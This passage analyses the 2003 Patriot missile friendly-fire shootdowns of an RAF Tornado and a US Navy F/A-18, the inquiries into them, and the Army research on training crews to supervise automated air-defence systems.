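The conclusion about teams has better support. Crowe stressed that watch teams train and function as a unit, and that a captain in battle cannot check every report. In the laboratory, support staff who passed information late or in the wrong form visibly hampered experienced commanders. The quality of the support staff varied so much that Hutchins and Kowalski decided to fill four of the six positions with trained assistants in later experiments. This made the commanders' results easier to compare, but it also removed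 the kind of unreliable reporting that had misled Rogers. A crew training to catch errors would need to practice with unreliable reports, a colleague who is sometimes confidently wrong, and a readout that someone has to remember to check.

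## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting a computer that had misidentified them. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator of a Royal Air Force Tornado, which the system had labelled an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April, two more Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system reported a ballistic missile. Because the automation itself was wrong, these cases bear more directly on how to train a supervisor than the Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner, in which the crew misread correct information from their computer.

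The Army board of inquiry's reports are secret, and much of what the public knows about them comes from John Hawley, the Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led the reports on missile crews described earlier. He read the board's documents, but he had a stake in the argument.

### What the crews expected to see

In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a contractor's engineer traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American antimissile system of the 1970s meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, where it is much easier to misidentify aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when units used it against ballistic missiles. Hawley says that the Army left that war overconfident in the system,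 then reduced its crews' experience and training.

The training that remained was mainly against ballistic missiles. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, quoting an Army lessons-learned briefing, that Patriot's tactical control officers had trained this way for twelve years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

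Their orders in 2003 matched that training. Patriot units were to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With up to 40 American and 22 allied batteries deployed, there were millions of occasions on which a battery might observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

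The crews did well at the job they had practised. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles, none of which did any damage, and the Board judged eight engagements certain successes and the ninth a probable one. Anyone who blames the crews' fast, trusting responses for the two friendly-fire losses should also consider these engagements, although the Board conceded that the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

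### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

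The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track electronically, got no reply, and launched, as their rules of engagement allowed. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

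The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too wide. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and they also fitted a jet descending towards its base without answering queries. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado did not respond because its transponder had a fault. Ground crew had checked the set before engine start, and the navigator checked his switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory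 factor, though they would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The crew also lacked a picture of the wider airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it fired automatically. The board thought a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

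The engagement mode and the time the crew had to decide remain unsettled. The ministry does not name the mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that a person ordered the shot. The Defense Science Board, however, called the operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". The ministry gives the crew about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives them less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The ministry's figure probably deserves more weight, because the RAF board's investigators reconstructed this particular flight, while Hawley mentions his in passing, in a remark about ballistic missiles. A crew with a minute could look at the track again and perhaps make a call, but with ten seconds they could do little beyond what they had rehearsed.

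### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

White was near Karbala, in central Iraq, flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, according to the Central Command findings in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The centre, which coordinated the batteries' fire, designated the track as a missile, according to a press report reprinted in the AI Incident Database. Hawley explains that the tactical director at the centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries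 were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order released the system to engage, and it fired two interceptors.

Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, so in that account there was no object where the computer showed one. Central Command's summary describes the jet as misidentified but gives no reason. The interceptors were PAC-3s, which must hit their target directly and find it with their own seekers late in flight. Hawley believes they searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18 because it was nearby. If so, checking the track's height and speed might have exposed nothing, because the track did not come from an aircraft.

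Central Command wrote that the staff had to launch quickly, but they could still have aborted the missiles in flight. The Army board decided that they had enough evidence to do so, and recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually leave too little time to ask permission, so in practice this took Patriot out of the war.

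### Which competence would have caught the errors

The table lists the points at which someone might have stopped each shot. The last two columns are inferences from the published accounts, because no inquiry tested what differently trained crews would have done.

| Point in the sequence | Would a rehearsed check have caught it? | Would understanding the system have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado: the computer labels a descending jet a missile | No, the display looked as it should for a real missile | Possibly, if the crew knew how wide the criteria were |
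| Tornado: no reply to the electronic query | No, the crew made this check and it supported the error | Partly, if they knew how often the equipment failed |
| Tornado: no picture of nearby air traffic | Perhaps, by a relayed call, if they had a full minute | No, they lacked the data |
| Tornado: the crew fire | Only if the drill included a pause | Possibly, by predicting that the track would change |
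| F/A-18: interference creates a missile track | Probably not | Only if they knew that this could happen |
| F/A-18: the order to bring launchers to ready | Yes, by stating the engagement mode first | Yes |
| F/A-18: no one aborts the missiles | Disputed | Disputed |

The electronic query is the obvious check to drill, but in the Tornado case it did harm. The computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile. When the crew sent their query and got no reply, they were seeing the same evidence again, but it must have seemed like confirmation. An operator who knew how the classifier worked, or who knew that Mode 4 often failed, as many training exercises had shown, would have given the silence less weight. The remaining evidence was an object descending towards the battery in a sky crowded with coalition aircraft.

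Even that operator would have risked losing the battery's radar by waiting to be sure, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for it. The RAF board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. A drill could include such a pause, but pausing only makes sense when anti-radiation missiles are rare. Against an enemy with plenty of them, it would get people killed. Commanders could decide in advance for each war whether crews should pause, and crews would then need to know the rule rather than the reasons for it.

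The strongest argument for drill comes from the F/A-18 shootdown, when the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley thinks he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A fixed procedure, in which anyone giving that order first states the mode and the battery repeats it back, would have covered both possibilities. But the standby arrangement was less than two weeks old, and crews can have had little chance to practise it. Somebody also had to notice that under this arrangement, which was meant to prevent automatic shots, an order to ready the launchers could now make them fire. Noticing this takes an understanding of how the modes interact, but the crew did not need to have it, because the staff officers who devised the arrangement could have worked out the problem beforehand.

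The two batteries' reports could mislead operators in a subtler way. If nearby radars were interfering with one another, both reports of the same missile could have had the same cause, even though they seemed to corroborate each other. An operator could know this only if an engineer had foreseen it, and the engineers may not have.

Training could not help in another incident that Government Executive describes, because the crew had left their Patriot system on automatic while they took cover. The system wrongly identified an American F-16 as hostile and targeted it. The Defense Science Board reports that an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, apparently in the same incident. Nobody was hurt.

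### What the inquiries said about training

The Army board criticised the crews' training before deployment for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley and Mares take this to mean that units taught the air battle as a routine to master, the same way they taught soldiers to set up the equipment or pack it for a move. The board also wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

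That standard was Table VIII of the Army's gunnery tables, a numbered series used to certify Patriot soldiers and crews on everything from basic individual tasks to high-intensity air battles. Table VIII is the entry-level certificate for a crew, and experts told Hawley and Mares that it amounted to a learner's permit. A crew at this level can handle situations in which things are as they appear, so the Army was certifying routine expertise while relying on its crews to have more than that.

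The board's criticism is plausible, and the RAF inquiry reached a similar conclusion. It considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but found that they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The two inquiries were not wholly independent, because British and American investigators shared evidence. Neither inquiry compared crews. Table VIII was the common entry standard, so it presumably also applied to many of the crews who shot down real missiles. It may explain why Patriot crews in general were vulnerable to a false label, but it cannot explain why these two crews failed and others did not. The published findings also do not include a count of the false tracks that crews caught.

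Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach operator training or the written procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Correcting this failure to share information might not take years of developing expertise. A crew could have learned about the known errors in a briefing and then practiced handling them. It is less clear how much they would have remembered at 02:48, with a missile symbol closing on them.

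The Defense Science Board investigated between August 2003 and June 2004. In the unclassified extracts that Hawley and Mares quote, it asked for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises", meaning events trainees have not been told to expect. It also wanted Patriot to move from full automation towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach. The training was a means to that approach, since operators who will control engagements have to practise situations in which control matters. Hawley and Mares caution that recreating the surprises of 2003 in training would not be enough, since the next error may be different.

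A third inquiry began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how to keep operators alert through a day of boredom that might end in a minute of panic. He was troubled by what he called a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and an "absolute trust in automation". Both of Hawley's 2007 reports give the last phrase in that form, but his *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) quotes Vane as saying the milder "unwarranted trust".

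Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and autumn of 2004 on what became the Patriot Vigilance project. They read the boards' documents, interviewed experts around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Vane did not want another step-by-step account of the two shootdowns. He wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached the point where they were almost inevitable. The team made two recommendations in October 2004:

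- The Army should re-examine its automation concepts, the operators' role and its command arrangements, so that soldiers and not the system make the final decision to fire.
- It should develop more effective missile crews and command teams, and look again at the level of expertise that so lethal a system requires.

Only the second is about crews' ability, and the laboratory's later training plan grew out of it. The team mostly blamed decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made over many years. They found that the Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. In their view, the crews of 2003 did what they had been trained to do.

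Hawley had argued much of this before. In 1992 he wrote a working paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode, and a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. A prediction made eleven years ahead counts in favour of his diagnosis, but it also means that he held his explanation long before the losses he was asked to explain. The Defense Science Board finished its work before the laboratory reported, which gives the diagnosis some independent support. The two efforts were not fully independent, because Colonel Rob Jassey, the Army's manager for Patriot requirements, briefed the Board on training and the friendly-fire incidents and later asked the laboratory to extend its project.

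### The case that training mattered less

Training is a small part of most of the other findings. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, one of which covered both crew training and firing doctrine. The other seven were the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, its identification procedures, the Tornado's faulty transponder, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew. A British minister told Parliament that the contributory factors included the transponder, the classification criteria and the rules of engagement (Hansard, 2004).

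The Tornado's routing was one cause of the shootdown that no operator could have removed. The RAF board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, although early press reports had suggested that it strayed outside the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The planners who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the location of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles.

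The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls, the first two of which extended well beyond Patriot. First, Mode 4 identification "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks was used in a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. In discussing this third shortfall, the Board mentioned that operators had been trained to trust the software, and it wanted software, displays and training changed together.

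Outside critics went further. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had exposed Patriot's poor record in 1991, suggested that nearby batteries had picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, said the Army had never planned to have so many batteries working so close together. Postol also thought something was wrong with the interceptors' homing, because in both shootdowns they had steered far from the expected path to reach the jets. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, blamed the software. Postol was theorising without access to the secret reports, but Hawley later also attributed the false track in the F/A-18 shootdown to interference.

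Raytheon, which makes Patriot, responded by quoting the Board's remark that the main shortfalls lay outside Patriot. The company had an obvious interest in that reading, which omits the third shortfall. Still, the Tornado case largely supports it. According to the RAF board, a working transponder would have prevented the shot, and with tighter criteria the computer might never have displayed the aircraft to the crew as a missile.

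The F/A-18 case led the Army to add a control called Weapon Safe, because leaving launchers on standby had proved a poor way to stop automatic shots. Under Weapon Safe, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This protects against the tactical director's mistake even if the operator forgets the mode. It does not protect against a false label, because an operator who believes the display will consent, much as the Tornado's attackers apparently did.

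Better equipment did not reduce the need for skilled crews. In 2006 the Army tested a larger command post and new software written largely to correct the faults of 2003. Friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common in the test. The test unit's training had also fallen short, so the result does not show how much of the trouble came from the system and how much from its operators. Hawley's team had expected design changes to reduce the training burden somewhat, and was mildly surprised that each change altered how crews had to use the system and so gave them more to learn.

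## The Army laboratory's plan: drill first, then surprises

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory told the Army in October 2004 that it needed more capable missile crews, and then devised a two-stage plan to train them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) set out the reasoning in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, and Hawley and Mares rewrote it the following year as practical advice for battalion commanders. In the first stage, soldiers and then crews practise normal air battles until they are reliable, which gives them routine expertise. In the second, the same crews fight novel and confusing battles under an expert who immediately tells them what they did well or badly, and why. Over time, this should give them adaptive expertise.

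### Practising the normal battle

In the first stage, individual soldiers learn the basic ideas of air defence, how to operate the equipment, and the rudiments of fighting an air battle with it. An Army school could teach this material, which only prepares soldiers to benefit from crew training. Crews then practise on battles with "no tricks and few ambiguities" until they have shown they can handle a range of such battles.

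Hawley and Mares admit that this looks much like what schools and units were already doing. They wanted trainers to do it differently, starting with the scenario, the scripted air battle that a crew fights in a simulator. Operators respond to events, so trainees can practise only the decisions that the script calls for, and the scenario becomes most of the curriculum. If nothing in a script gives the crew a reason to doubt a track's label, for example, they get no practice at doubting one. Trainers should therefore analyse the job, list the decisions it demands, write events that force trainees to make them, and decide in advance what evaluators will count as success. The analysis must cover the current job, not the one the system was built for. The Defense Science Board complained in 2003 that the Army rarely does such analyses properly.

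After a group has used a scenario about three times, trainees recognise the battle and start playing to the script instead of learning from it. Neither of the laboratory's reports cites a study for the number, so it is probably a rule of thumb, but the effect is plausible. Drill is different, because a crew can still gain something from reloading a launcher the same way for the fiftieth time, whereas repeating an air battle that often mostly teaches them the answer to that battle. To learn from scenarios, crews need to practise the same kind of decision in changing circumstances, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

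Practice teaches little without feedback, which the Army gives in an after-action review, a discussion held when the exercise ends. The instructor has to explain which decisions were right or wrong and why, not just replay events, and do so soon enough for the crew to retry the part they failed. For example, a crew that had fired on a friendly jet with a dead transponder would need to hear why the missing reply was weak evidence that the jet was hostile. Telling them only that they had shot down a friendly would not correct their mental model. Hawley and colleagues watched units train and thought that much of the training was closer to free play, with crews running through a scenario without close expert supervision.

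Reviews of this kind need instructors who have done the job well and recently and who can also teach, which not every experienced operator can do. The Army has few such people because it moves soldiers on quickly. Hawley and colleagues point to Army aviation, where warrant officers remain pilots for their whole careers while commissioned officers go on to staff work and command. They argue that a missile operator's job is just as demanding and should offer a similar career.

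The last part of the plan is crew resource management, a type of civil aviation training that teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. It covers communication, sharing out tasks, keeping a common picture of the situation and managing risk. Hawley and Mares suggest adapting it for missile crews, because skilled individuals do not automatically make a skilled crew. They also think adaptive expertise develops best in crews that train and serve together, which is hard to arrange when soldiers keep changing posts. Coordination training could partly solve this problem. In Army research on attack-helicopter crews, it produced results equal to those of keeping the same crews together. However, that research measured mission performance and flight safety, and even a well-coordinated crew can agree on a false label.

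### Practising the abnormal one

In the second stage, trainers make the scenarios steadily more novel and ambiguous. Crews mainly learn to notice when a situation has stopped being ordinary, so that they drop their practised responses and start to reason. Hawley and colleagues argue that crews have to be free to fail, drawing on Gary Klein and Linda Pierce, who studied adaptive teams and argued that people build the mental models they need for problem-solving partly from their own mistakes. Advanced scenarios should make crews reconsider and replan. Crews should also rehearse known failures, including friendly fire, and try to imagine new ones. Their leader acts as a mentor throughout and helps them adjust who does what as the battle changes.

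Hawley and Mares write that adaptive expertise will develop as "a natural consequence" of following this strategy for long enough. This strong claim rests mainly on a 1998 chapter by the psychologist Steve Kozlowski in a book that came out of the Navy's research after the Vincennes shootdown. Neither report describes an experiment in which crews trained this way outperformed crews trained the old way. Hatano's follow-up studies cast doubt on the claim because years of practice seldom produced conceptual knowledge, but his abacus operators and pianists had no coach giving them increasingly unusual problems. The laboratory's team were less confident in 2006, when they repeated Klein and Pierce's caution that most crews could become adaptive but most would not. They blamed too little time, poor training and trainees' lack of motivation to study the system in depth.

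### One battalion's gunnery tables

To show how a unit could apply the scheme, Hawley and Mares used the certification programme of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment. Its twelve gunnery tables form three blocks, with a fourth block to keep skills up afterwards. The battalion rates the difficulty of its simulated battles by Reticule Aim Level, which reaches 16 at the final certificate.

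| Block | Who trains | Main content | Battle difficulty | What the last table certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Tables I–IV | Individuals | Setting up and starting the system, maintenance checks, switches and symbols, first air battles | Levels 1–5 | The soldier can do every task for the position and fight a low-intensity battle |
| Intermediate, Tables V–VIII | Crews | Planning a defence, airspace orders, daytime moves, missile reloading | Levels 6–11 | The crew can fight a mid-intensity battle |
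| Advanced, Tables IX–XII | Crews | The same work, with moves at night | Levels 12–16 | The crew can fight a high-intensity battle |
| Sustainment | Crews and individuals | Reading manuals, tactical seminars, refresher training | None stated | No further certificate |

The first two blocks correspond to the two parts of stage one. Unit trainers doubted that soldiers who had nominally reached the Table IV standard at the Army's school had really done so. Hawley and Mares took no side, but noted that repeating the basics would help either way because air-battle skills fade quickly.

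A crew that passes Table VIII has a "Go" on every task and can fight a battle at level 11, but Hawley and Mares still call it a novice crew. It practised on normal problems, so the certificate is no evidence of what it would do with a wrong label. They therefore distinguish a certified crew from a qualified one. Units may need the certificate to report their readiness, but commanders should not read it as proof that training is finished.

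They regard the advanced block as the start of something closer to adaptive expertise, and say the programme closely matches their scheme. The battalion's task lists give some reason to doubt this. Table XII lists the same seven tasks as Table VIII, and the air-defence tasks in both concern hostile aircraft and ballistic missiles. No table lists a friendly aircraft that the computer has misidentified, or any other automation error. Individual scenarios may have included such events, but the programme as written makes the battle more intense and does not mention surprise, which is a different kind of difficulty. An operator with many real missiles to deal with has less time to question any one track, so a more intense battle without surprises could teach a crew to rely on the computer more.

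### What the scheme rejects and what it keeps

Hawley and Mares write that crew drills "are not a suitable training method for Air Defense Operations", the Army's name for fighting the air battle, but they also make routine proficiency the foundation of everything else. These positions are mostly compatible because they apply to different kinds of tasks. Setting up a battery or packing it for a move follows a fixed sequence, and a few clear rules cover the exceptions. In an air battle, outside cues determine what the crew should do next, and more than one sequence of actions can lead to a good result. A trainee might meet the standard for each separate task and still not know how to fight the battle.

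The laboratory's researchers therefore keep drill for the linear work. Table I consists largely of drills and equipment checks, and nobody at the laboratory proposed removing them. The researchers also keep repetition, but reject a fixed sequence as a way of learning to fight and a series of passed tasks as proof of competence. They also reject the "crew drill mentality", the belief that there is only one right way to do a thing. Stage one of the air-battle training is repeated practice on varied but ordinary problems, which is not procedural drill in the strict sense.

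A ban on drill in the air battle still seems too broad. Parts of the battle are short fixed sequences, such as the order to hold fire, or the read-back of the engagement mode that might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003. Such sequences may even help a crew to adapt. Neville, Fowlkes and colleagues (2003), in *Facilitating Team Adaptivity in a Dynamic and Complex Tactical Environment*, argue that accepted methods define which events and responses are normal, so a team notices anomalies sooner and its members can predict one another's actions. Their example is the written tactical standards of American F-16 squadrons, which guide pilots but leave them room to adjust. They based the argument on other people's research while designing a training system for those squadrons, and did not test it. Their argument suggests that a good crew continues to use routines as it adapts.

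The order of the stages raises a harder problem, since a crew may spend months learning to trust the computer before it meets a false label. In 2006 the laboratory's team listed the Army's "crawl, walk, run" method among the practices that produce crews who cannot adapt, at least where trainers use it to spare trainees from mistakes. In 2007 the team wrote that one must learn to walk before one can run, and kept tricks out of stage one. Klein and Pierce's training aims, which Neville and colleagues list, include putting at least one malfunction or breakdown into every exercise. That would avoid the long period of unbroken trust. But a beginner who cannot yet read the display would learn little from a false track, and a crew that meets a fault in every exercise will come to expect one.

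Hawley and colleagues left open the related question of whether operators should first learn on less automated equipment. With manual systems, people move gradually from simple tasks to complex ones. Automated systems often don't allow this progression, and they filter out some of the information learners would use to build up patterns. If Hawley and colleagues are right to worry about this, practising normal battles at an ordinary Patriot console may be a poor foundation for later training, however well instructors run it.

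### When surprises become routine

The Defense Science Board's request for unbriefed surprises fits stage two, but Hawley and Mares warn that trainees may assume the surprises they have practised cover the full range. Hawley and colleagues, following Jens Rasmussen, explain that repetition makes an abnormal event in the training programme familiar, so crews treat it as one more known fault instead of an example of a whole class of faults. Recognising a jet mislabelled as an anti-radiation missile could save a life if that error recurs, but after enough repetitions this skill is part of a crew's routine expertise.

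Research on other experts makes the warning more credible. Neville and colleagues cite a study by Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner, who found that expert bush firefighters predicted a fire's spread by different rules depending on whether they were fighting it or burning back vegetation on purpose. The physics is the same, but the experts' knowledge was tied to the job in which they had learned it. In an earlier experiment, Lewandowsky and other colleagues showed one group of trainees a diagram of all the factors that affect a fire before they practised on simulated ones. These trainees made more accurate decisions than a group who learned without specific instructions, and they were more likely to consider the slope of the ground as well as the wind. The experiment shows that a general explanation can help practice, but not that it beats an equal amount of drill, since the other group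 received neither.

For air defence, the equivalent of the diagram would be an account of how the classifier goes wrong. Hawley and colleagues recommend telling operators how reliable the system is, what causes its errors, and which situations bring them on, so that they trust it more in some circumstances than in others. They cite laboratory findings that people can manage imperfect automation if they have been warned what its faults are and what causes them, although automation that is right less than 75 per cent of the time is worse than none. Developers would have to test the system until it failed and tell users honestly what they found. Hawley and colleagues say it is unclear whether even well-prepared operators could judge in battle when to trust the system.

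Errors that nobody has discovered would remain. For these the team propose mindfulness, which they describe as "intelligent wariness" and take from studies of air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Organisations like these treat each near miss as a sign of a larger problem, and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. The idea is appealing, but it gives a trainer much less to schedule than a scenario does, and the team concede that people find it difficult to stay wary for long.

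### The Post-Deployment Build 6 trial

While the laboratory was writing its reports, its staff were watching a unit train for a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), which was meant to fix the faults of 2003. The unit first took the standard course for new equipment and then trained its own crews, from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006, before an operational test. The instructors completed the training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance goals.

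Hawley, in his 2007 review, blamed five faults:

- Trainers concentrated on holding the events, not on what the soldiers could do afterwards.
- They did not focus on the air battle, which was the unit's main task in the test.
- The performance standards were inadequate.
- The training methods were unsuitable.
- The after-action reviews gave crews too little feedback.

Most of these faults would harm the first stage of training as much as the second. A defender of drill could fairly say that the unit needed to be taught the basics to a clear standard before facing surprises. The trial is therefore better evidence for the laboratory's view that foundations come first, and for its complaints about feedback and standards, than for the claim that novel scenarios produce adaptive crews. Because the unit did not follow the two-stage scheme, the result is not evidence for or against the second stage.

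The poor preparation also damaged the test. Planners restricted or rewrote events to suit what the crews could manage, which Hawley calls "re-scripting", so the test showed little about how the system would perform with trained crews. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, reported in 2006 that a whole battalion could not be thoroughly evaluated because only one hardware simulator had been available. A year later DOT&E found that the software had increased some operators' workload and that some operations demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army's own evaluators reached almost the same conclusion in almost the same words, so the two findings may well come from the same evidence.

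The response to the test helps to explain why training problems persisted. When a test exposes a fault in hardware or software, the Army requires the programme's manager to produce a plan for fixing it before the system's release, and an independent evaluator tracks its progress. The evaluator of PDB-6 judged that it could not demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training and could only tell them about the problem. According to Hawley, his team came under enormous pressure to support a conditional release on the promise of later repairs, and the request for that release mostly left out the operators' difficulties.

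### What had lasted by 2017

In 2007 Hawley still expected schools and units to move from traditional crew drills towards coached practice and active thinking, and one battalion had hosted a first demonstration of new training methods. His account ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, was more sober. The most important gain, he wrote, was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. The Army had also added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications.

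Most of this was added to the old courses without making them substantially longer. The Army had not adopted the recommended new approaches to training operators and crews, and soldiers still left the console before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests of new software, especially when operators faced unscripted situations they had neither seen nor trained for. In effect, the Army had taken the known surprises from the laboratory's scheme without the long preparation around them, and the result was what the 2006 and 2007 reports had warned of. However, Hawley gives no count of these errors or of the errors that crews caught.

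He had also become less confident in training. He wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. He still thought that crews needed deep expertise, built by working through difficult cases, but he now listed it as one of three requirements. The other two were users who accept that the system is fallible and a way of developing weapons that lets designers go back and change them.

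Evidence from outside Hawley's team supports the gloomier part of his account. After the test of the PDB-7 software, DOT&E reported in 2013 that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", and that this had also been true of earlier versions. The following year DOT&E added that no money was available to fix this and that management had accepted the risk to the next test's assessment. In 2016 DOT&E listed the shortfall among the problems that could harm the next version, PDB-8, if the Army did not correct them. In its 2017 report, DOT&E found that training had been inadequate in the PDB-8 test too, the fourth version in a row with this problem.

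Patriot nevertheless engaged all five targets in the PDB-8 test. The two results are compatible, since the crews of 2003 also hit the missiles they had trained to hit. DOT&E's public summaries do not define a complex engagement, and its full report on the test, issued in April 2018, is classified. A complex engagement might involve a misidentified aircraft, or simply many missiles at once. The finding therefore confirms that training fell short over more than a decade, but it does not settle whether crews needed more drill or a better understanding of the system.

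The Army would also have had trouble finding time for either. According to Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that late repairs were cutting into soldiers' training while more than half the Patriot force was deployed, stationed abroad or preparing to deploy.

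## The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The Army's air-defence school also had doubts about how it decided what Patriot crews should learn. In 2013 it asked for help from the Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences, which is separate from the laboratory where Hawley worked. The institute's researchers re-examined the existing training, then built desktop software meant to give new crew members some of an expert's judgement without years at a console. They tested it on twenty soldiers.

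### What the usual analysis leaves out

The Army plans its courses with a front-end analysis, which normally breaks a job into tasks and sets a standard for each. This suits skills taught by drill. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, reviewed the research on Patriot and found three recurring concerns: operators lacked expertise with a highly automated system, their skills faded, and crews communicated badly. They proposed expanding the analysis to cover the crew as a unit and what experts can do that merely qualified operators cannot.

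The institute then applied this broader analysis to Patriot's air-battle training. The researchers asked operators who had served on deployment to describe an unpredictable event, how they noticed it and what they needed to know to deal with it (Drzymala, Buehner and colleagues, 2015, *Alternative Front End Analysis for Automated Complex Systems*). They also asked less experienced operators what they found hard to learn.

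The interviews showed that operators could pass their certification without understanding the reasons for their actions, because evaluators scored performance and did not consistently check understanding. Crews apparently had no formal training in crew resource management or situation awareness, and learned teamwork through repeated exercises. Operators gained their deeper knowledge of the system from experience, coaching by colleagues and private study. These findings did not surprise the experts interviewed, but earlier analyses had given the Army no way to turn them into training requirements.

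The method was likely from the start to find a need for adaptive expertise, because the researchers assumed that qualified and expert operators perform much alike on routine work and so asked mainly about difficult or ambiguous events. If experts are also better partly because their routines are quicker and more reliable, these interviews would probably have missed it. The finding about certification is stronger because it concerns what evaluators check.

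### Nine situations that make a crew think

Work on the software ran from September 2014 to May 2016. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings began by interviewing 25 trainers and leaders at the air-defence school and 30 in operational units, as they report in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017). They also watched a specialist team certify two battalions for deployment. Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, of 20 to 45 minutes each. Although the simulator's operators were good at adding novel events, crews faced decisions that went beyond reordering priorities only once or twice a day.

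When a crew did badly, trainers reran the same battle or a close variation, and the crew tended to reapply the steps it already knew. The aim, in the researchers' words, was "doing it right, not necessarily understanding why it was right". Experts told the researchers that judgement would come with experience, but could not say which experiences or skills they meant.

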